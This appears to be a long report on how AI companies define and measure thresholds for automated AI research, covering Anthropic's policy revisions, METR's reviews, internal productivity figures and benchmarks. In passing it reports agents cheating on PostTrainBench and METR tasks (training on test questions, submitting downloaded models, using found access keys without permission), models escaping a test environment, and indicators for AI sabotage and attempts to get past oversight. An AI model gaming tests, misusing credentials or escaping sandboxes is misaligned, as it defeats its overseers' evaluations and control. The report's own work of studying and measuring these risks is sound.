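Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Its closest equivalent was a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint and added a new one for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the new threshold into one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

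On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with a single one, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems took over some of the lower threshold's purpose.

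The new wording lasted five weeks. Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic said it meant the pace. In July it considered a case where AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors, such as a shortage of chips, slow it down by as much, so the overall rate stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. That makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but a company in that position would already depend on AI for much of its progress, and its staff might understand the work no better than if the pace had doubled.

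Under the July version, Anthropic's models can cross the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to become good enough to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost. This test allows a higher cost than full automation as defined here, and is possibly narrower in scope, since the executives who decide what to train may not count as research scientists. The second is for the company to observe or expect progress at both twice the rate it would otherwise have expected and twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely.

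AI could double the pace of algorithmic research and still leave Anthropic well short of its threshold, which is a doubling of the overall rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

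Crossing the threshold also has limited consequences. Anthropic would pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and test its models more thoroughly for dangerous goals. It calls these plans "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it can revise them. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated computer networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". Anthropic had also begun the security projects by April, without waiting to cross the threshold.

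The policy's strictest standards are recommendations for the whole industry. They say that a developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by a leading state and the company's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its earlier policy promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but the company now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the company's unilateral commitment at this threshold is to pursue its published goals. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong protections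 and its own are weaker.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, originally rated a model Critical for "model autonomy" if, among other things, it could do AI research entirely by itself, for instance by finding and confirming a way to halve the compute a task needs. The April 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a separate category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk, leaving only High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

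OpenAI's framework defines its High level by how much a model helps the company's researchers compared with 2024. The Critical level covers recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks each, a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

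OpenAI's speed test for Critical is far more demanding than Anthropic's. A company whose progress tripled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's test would also give a late warning, because if "several months" means three, the company would have gone through three generations of models before it could confirm that it had crossed the line. The superhuman researcher test is supposed to give earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no criterion for "superhuman". A criterion is necessary because models already beat people at some research tasks.

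At the High threshold, OpenAI withholds a model from release until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a fixed prohibition. The same critique points out that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would end the halt, so the company could decide at the time that its existing ones were enough. OpenAI may also change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

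Google DeepMind has moved away from using numbers to define its thresholds. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example of the lower threshold, and described the higher threshold as automating the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. By 2025 the lower threshold had become progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, and the higher threshold required AI to match the cost of a human team rather than undercut it. The main safeguard at both thresholds is protecting model weights from theft. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach these thresholds.

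### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* shows how a company applies such a threshold. It covers four kinds of catastrophe, and its section on automated research and development runs to about five pages. The argument has four steps:

1. Automated research in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI could upset the balance of power, or let AI systems with dangerous goals do unlimited harm. This becomes plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance those fields.
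2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for the others.
3. Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, let alone all the company's AI research.
4. The risk of catastrophe was therefore "very low", and would be even if every developer had similar models and practices.

Nearly all the evidence concerned the third step. Opus 4.6 solved an average of about 21 of 45 difficult software problems. It reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On a second internal set, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if the score had been below 0.6. Anthropic could therefore no longer use either internal set to show that the model fell short of that level.

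The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model was more than 50 per cent likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. The company reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

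The survey tested Anthropic's entry-level standard, which the company had just replaced with a doubling of the pace of progress. It was the wrong test for the new threshold because a model can speed up research a great deal without being able to hold a junior job. The only direct evidence on pace was a set of charts tracking how quickly the company's models had improved. Anthropic's best estimate, made with "low confidence", was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

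### METR's review

METR began its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in March and published it in May. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR based its own conclusion partly on tests it had run and partly on the public's use of Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

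Its most serious criticism of the survey was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 had privately put the chance that a model could soon replace junior researchers at 40 per cent, which would not be reassuring.

Five of the 16 people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either judged a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with those who had given the reassuring answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly changed their answer, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below half, some of them after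 a conversation with the company, and one did not say.

The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next level of safeguards, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought 16 people was a small sample and, based on its own experiments, doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

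METR's most important objection was that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration, since progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the overall direction. This objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. METR also wanted an argument for the second step, that AI research would reveal the danger before other fields did. It thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had only asserted it.

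METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest", which the survey had used when asking about improvements to the supporting software. METR removed both criticisms from an updated version of its review but advised people to read the original. These were the easiest points to fix, since better answer options would have required a new survey and answering the objection about acceleration required a different argument.

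Anthropic's later assessments came closer to meeting that objection. According to a news story carried by Webull, the company said in August that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. It said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. It also gave METR extensive private data for a review of the new report.

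### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic maintained through 2026 that its models were getting closer to the threshold but had not reached it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company judged that it had not met the reworded threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and rated the risk from automated AI research as low.

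On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Alongside the review, METR published its estimate that AI was making research and development at Anthropic nearly twice as fast. Less than a week later, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either.

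In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of gaslighting its readers, citing METR's central estimate of about 1.9, with values up to 3 possible. The accusation goes too far, because the definition has several conditions and 1.9 is less than 2. But METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.9 from 2, so whether his objection holds depends on what a company should do when it cannot tell whether the figure has reached 2.

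OpenAI has faced the same problem with cyberattacks. After its models broke out of a test environment in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether the models had reached the framework's Critical level. One expert thought the level might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the episode did not qualify, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI treated its doubt about a later model as a reason to act, announcing that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

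OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below even its High threshold for self-improvement when it released the model in August 2025. Since then it has announced an automated research intern, which is not far from the skilled assistant that defines High. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 documentation that no outside organisation had tested. Google's November 2025 assessment placed Gemini 3 Pro below both of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research, but that assessment is now a year old.

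### What this means for legislators

The companies deserve some credit for publishing thresholds before any law required them to. METR could find fault with Anthropic's reasoning only because the company had put it in writing and let outsiders see the questionnaire. Anthropic also records each change to its policy and explains most of them. A company can fix a bad definition in weeks, while a legislature may take years.

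The same freedom lets a company move a threshold as it gets close to crossing it. Anthropic dropped its entry-level standard when it was becoming difficult to show that its models fell short of that standard. It clarified its threshold in April and July, and both times it chose the reading that made the threshold harder to cross. There were good reasons for these changes, and there is no evidence that Anthropic made them in bad faith, but a company close to its own limit can often find good reasons to change it. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the changes. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

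Anthropic has also shifted the burden of proof. In 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from its thresholds. Under the 2026 wording, the company crosses the threshold for AI research if it determines that it has. Uncertainty used to count against the developer and now counts in its favour. A legislator could leave the number at 2 and still change the outcome by changing who bears the burden of proof.

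Anthropic must get a full outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and that the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. The trust can request a review in other cases, and Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR in, but an outside check is least certain when the company wrongly believes that a model is below the threshold.

Reviewers have depended on the company's permission too. Anthropic could veto METR's May review, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in October on similar terms. Anthropic used neither veto. By November it could only remove confidential information, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.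 Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate worry because proof that a method speeds up AI research also shows others how to do it. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could examine such evidence without publishing it.

A law that simply required companies to obey their own thresholds could also lead them to promise less, because the company with the strictest policy would face the greatest legal risk. Companies already separate their voluntary policies from their legal obligations to some extent. OpenAI's document for complying with Californian and European rules uses only the "relevant parts" of its framework, and Anthropic handles statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents.

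Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than developers, decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. A rule covering every frontier developer would also weaken the main excuse that Anthropic and OpenAI give for relaxing their safeguards, which is that a competitor might not have any.

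## Measures of automation inside AI companies

A threshold such as Anthropic's doubling of progress is only useful if someone can measure how far AI has taken over research and what difference that has made. The published figures describe three different quantities:

- the share of the work that AI does;
- the speed-up of each worker, meaning how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it;
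- the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, meaning how much faster a company's models improve.

Anthropic has published the most, and its figures show how far apart the three can be.

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | How people obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work | Over 80% of merged code, May 2026 | Software traced lines to Claude |
| Share of work | 26% of research and development, August 2026 | Anthropic's own measurement |
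| Speed-up of workers | 8 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Count of merged lines |
| Speed-up of workers | 4 times as much output, March 2026 | Poll of 130 staff |
| Speed-up of workers | 12 times, October 2026 | Informal polls on Slack |
| Speed-up of progress | About 2 times, October 2026 | METR's assessment |

### The share of the work

The first figure is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company can trace to Claude. It was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic considers 80 per cent conservative, because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

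Lines of code are a poor measure of research. A line in a routine test counts as much as a line that changes how a model learns, and deciding what to train may involve no code. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

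The 26 per cent figure is closer to what a legislator would want to know. It covers research and development work that AI completed by itself with only high-level human supervision, roughly level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the figure was 1 per cent in March 2026, so it doubled nearly five times in five months. That pace cannot continue, because two more doublings would take the figure past 100 per cent. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated the trend. He expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and considered nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining work is not much harder to automate than the first 26 per cent was.

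The share of work done by AI also depends on how work is counted. If Anthropic counted tasks, a thousand small repairs would outweigh one decision about a large training run, while counting the hours people would have needed would give a slow chore more weight than a quick but important judgement. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because AI changes which work a company does. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done the work without Claude.

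Suppose a laboratory's staff do 100 units of work, and AI adds 35 units of chores that the staff had always put off. AI's share of the work is now 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent, although it has not replaced anyone.

Other companies have described their use of AI without measuring its share of the work. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute spent on internal coding models shows how heavily it uses its agents, but gives little indication of how much it gains from them. AI also still does some tasks poorly, which can delay the rest of the work. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems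 that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### The speed-up of each worker

Lines of code merged per engineer stayed flat at Anthropic from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so the company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change.

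Anthropic also rates how well Claude does in real coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judges whether a session has succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

To measure productivity more directly, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. It asked how much they produced with the model Mythos Preview compared with no AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes chores like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

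The best-known evidence for that comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer with AI. One of them admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to being surprised and to feeling less confident since then about sensing a speed-up.

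The slowdown finding is dated, since it concerned the tools of early 2025 and projects that the programmers knew very well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that later tools do speed developers up. The trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, because programmers who had just finished the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

METR has found it hard to repeat the experiment. In a follow-up, some developers avoided taking part or held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to work without AI. The data therefore often lacked the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thought its new estimate of how much AI helped was probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off other developers. Researchers at AI companies, where the measurement matters most, would presumably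 be even less willing to work without AI on randomly chosen tasks, so this method is the least practical there even though it is the most reliable.

People can also be right that AI speeds up their own work while their employer gains much less. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who compared programmers' activity with the software it produced. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

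### From faster workers to faster progress

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting even larger gains. In emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that Claude was improving 12 times faster.

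Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much researchers would have to speed up for overall progress to double. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

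pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If the company has no extra compute for experiments, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates, with wide uncertainty, that researchers would need to be roughly ten times faster at everything they do, including thinking, reading and typing. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less than this, because they would have to coordinate.

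Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak support, since the polls are unreliable and the calculation could easily have given 5 or 20. Other estimates are very different. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers would double progress. It quotes Anthropic as saying that a doubling would take an effect about ten times larger than the one it had observed, or roughly 40 times. If staff really had been four times as productive in March, Anthropic would already have been close to its threshold on Redwood's estimate, but nowhere near it on its own. Even a well-designed staff survey cannot settle whether a company has crossed such a line while the conversion from staff productivity to progress is this uncertain.

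### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The alternative is to measure the models' progress directly and then ask what caused it. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held around 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

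METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports another possible conflict of interest. A member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

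METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the company never released could still count. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Adding the internal models, which outsiders could not have measured, made that explanation less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

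The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of those versions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The best models also answer nearly everything correctly on many of the benchmarks, so those scores can hardly rise further.

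After also weighing the interviews and other internal data, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks with easily checked results, and METR is unsure how far it carries over to messier work.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

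METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

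The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index had been rising 90 per cent faster since April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The earlier acceleration does not undermine METR's measurement, because nearly all of METR's baseline period comes after April 2024. But a new training method can evidently nearly double the pace without AI having taken over the research, so the cause of an acceleration cannot be inferred from its size alone.

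The most specific challenge to the 80 per cent figure comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out the compute that goes into training, but a company also needs compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers several times faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them correspondingly more chips, and those chips then deserve some of the credit. Tadepalli uses this model:

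software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that figure gives AI a share of 44 per cent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's true share is below half.

METR's figure may therefore combine two causes, but the extra compute is inferred from Anthropic's incentives. It is also debatable whether the chips should count separately, since the company might not have bought or reassigned them if AI had not produced so many more experiments to run. If much of the acceleration comes from compute for experiments, a regulator could slow it by limiting that compute, even if AI kept helping researchers. This is why Tadepalli thinks the finding favours such limits.

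METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So Anthropic may have reached a doubling while still well short of full automation.

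### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. The public can therefore partly check the 1.9 figure but not the 80 per cent figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

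METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and improving capabilities. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it some reason to soften such criticism.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private statements have differed in emphasis. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up of its research below 2. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".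 By early November, Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, according to Cotra, who thinks the company has already met it.

The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own account. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that until then most details about the technology and its risks had come from the companies themselves. But the assessment covers one company over eleven weeks, and took place because Anthropic invited METR in.

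### Fourteen proposed indicators

Regular measurement would require companies to agree on what to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by Chan and colleagues in March 2026, proposes 14 indicators. Several track what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work and by leaving detailed logs. It could also widen the gap, because AI produces more work to check and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

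| Indicator | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on research tasks | Companies publish many |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | A few studies |
| 3. Staged attempts by AI to get past oversight | Related tests exist, including one at OpenAI |
| 4. Tests for sabotage, deception and similar behaviour | Several companies publish results |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Outsiders estimate it; Anthropic redacted its own estimates |
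| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Anthropic has run several |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Needs a survey |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Needs tracking software |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Anthropic has done a related check |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies disclose some incidents |
| 11. Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies hold the data |
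| 12. Compute used for each activity | OpenAI has published one figure |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Outsiders estimate it |
| 14. Actions AI may take with or without approval | Companies would have to compile a list |

Anthropic's check in the ninth row found that an automated Claude review would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A full version of the indicator would compare defect rates under different amounts of human review to help show whether human reviewers were contributing anything.

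Chan and colleagues don't think any single indicator is reliable enough. A falling number of researchers would suggest automation, but a rising number would not rule it out, because a company can hire quickly while handing more work to AI. Compute may take up more of the budget because AI has replaced staff, or because chips have become more expensive. Some indicators are more useful together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and its work also had more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

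Companies already know their headcount and spending, and Chan and colleagues consider those figures and the distribution of compute relatively straightforward to track. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the commercially sensitive figures, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Time-tracking raises privacy problems and would need new software, while counting subversion attempts requires an agreed definition and a way to detect them.

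The seventh, eighth and fourteenth indicators bear most directly on full automation. Together they would show who makes the important decisions, what work people still do and what AI may do without approval. All three describe current practice, so a company that kept unnecessary staff could appear less able to automate than it is. A regulator would still learn more from them than from the share of code, and they are among the indicators that companies have done least to develop.

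## Tests of what models can do in AI research

Company records mostly show what AI does, and outsiders need permission to see them. Anyone with access to a model can test what it can do, so a capability trigger would depend heavily on tests. But most existing tests focus on designing, coding and running experiments.

### How a test of research ability works

METR published an early test, RE-Bench, in 2024. AI agents and human experts attempted the same open-ended tasks, such as training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, and a program scored the results. The tasks soon became easier for AI models. METR's main test set includes five of them, and METR (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.5 had passed four of these in at most half its attempts at each. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, passed the same four in 86 to 100 per cent of its attempts.

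*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger piece of a developer's work, post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent was given a small model without this training, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent received no code, data or suggested method. With four models and seven benchmarks, the full test has 28 such jobs.

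The overall score is a weighted average across the benchmarks:

weight ∝ 1 / (score of the official version − score of the untrained version)

The model's own developer post-trained the official version. That post-training raises scores on function calling (using software tools correctly) from 1.5 to 85 per cent, but on graduate-level science only from 8.5 to 36.2 per cent. A point gained in science therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained in function calling.

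A language model checks each run for cheating, and any agent it catches gets the untrained model's score. Some agents trained on the test questions, submitted a finished model they had downloaded, or used access keys they found to generate data without permission.

In March 2026 the best agent, using Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 for the untrained models and 51.1 for the official versions. Some of that gain was probably shallow, because the untrained models reached 18.1 per cent when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Later agents have done better. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 per cent on one of the four models, compared with 44.8 for the official version. The model the agent trained was better than the official version at function calling (93.5 per cent to 84) but far worse at creative writing (13.6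 to 49.2).

Agents that matched the official scores would not have matched the developers' staff, because an official model has to be good at everything, while an agent can train a separate model for each benchmark. The agent is also at a disadvantage, since it has only ten hours of chip time and official post-training can take thousands.

Researchers have also begun trying to raise scores on PostTrainBench specifically. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that do so by giving the agent a more structured procedure, and describes a way to generate similar tasks for training models. Future gains may partly reflect practice at this kind of problem.

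### Time horizons

METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks into one number. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success. The calculation has four steps:

1. Time people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If it has no successful attempt, researchers estimate the time.

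2. Test the model. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

3. Fit a curve. The model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

   chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. A larger β means a steeper fall.

4. Read off the horizons. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

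Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Opus 4.6. The model then has an 82 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50 per cent chance at 12 hours and a 30 per cent chance at 48 hours. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the figures are closer to the time a new employee would need than to the time someone familiar with the project would need.

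In November 2026, METR published new results in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

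METR had to add much longer tasks for the update because the old set had become too easy for models. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took people eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a handful of long tasks, so the error range becomes very wide. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

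| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

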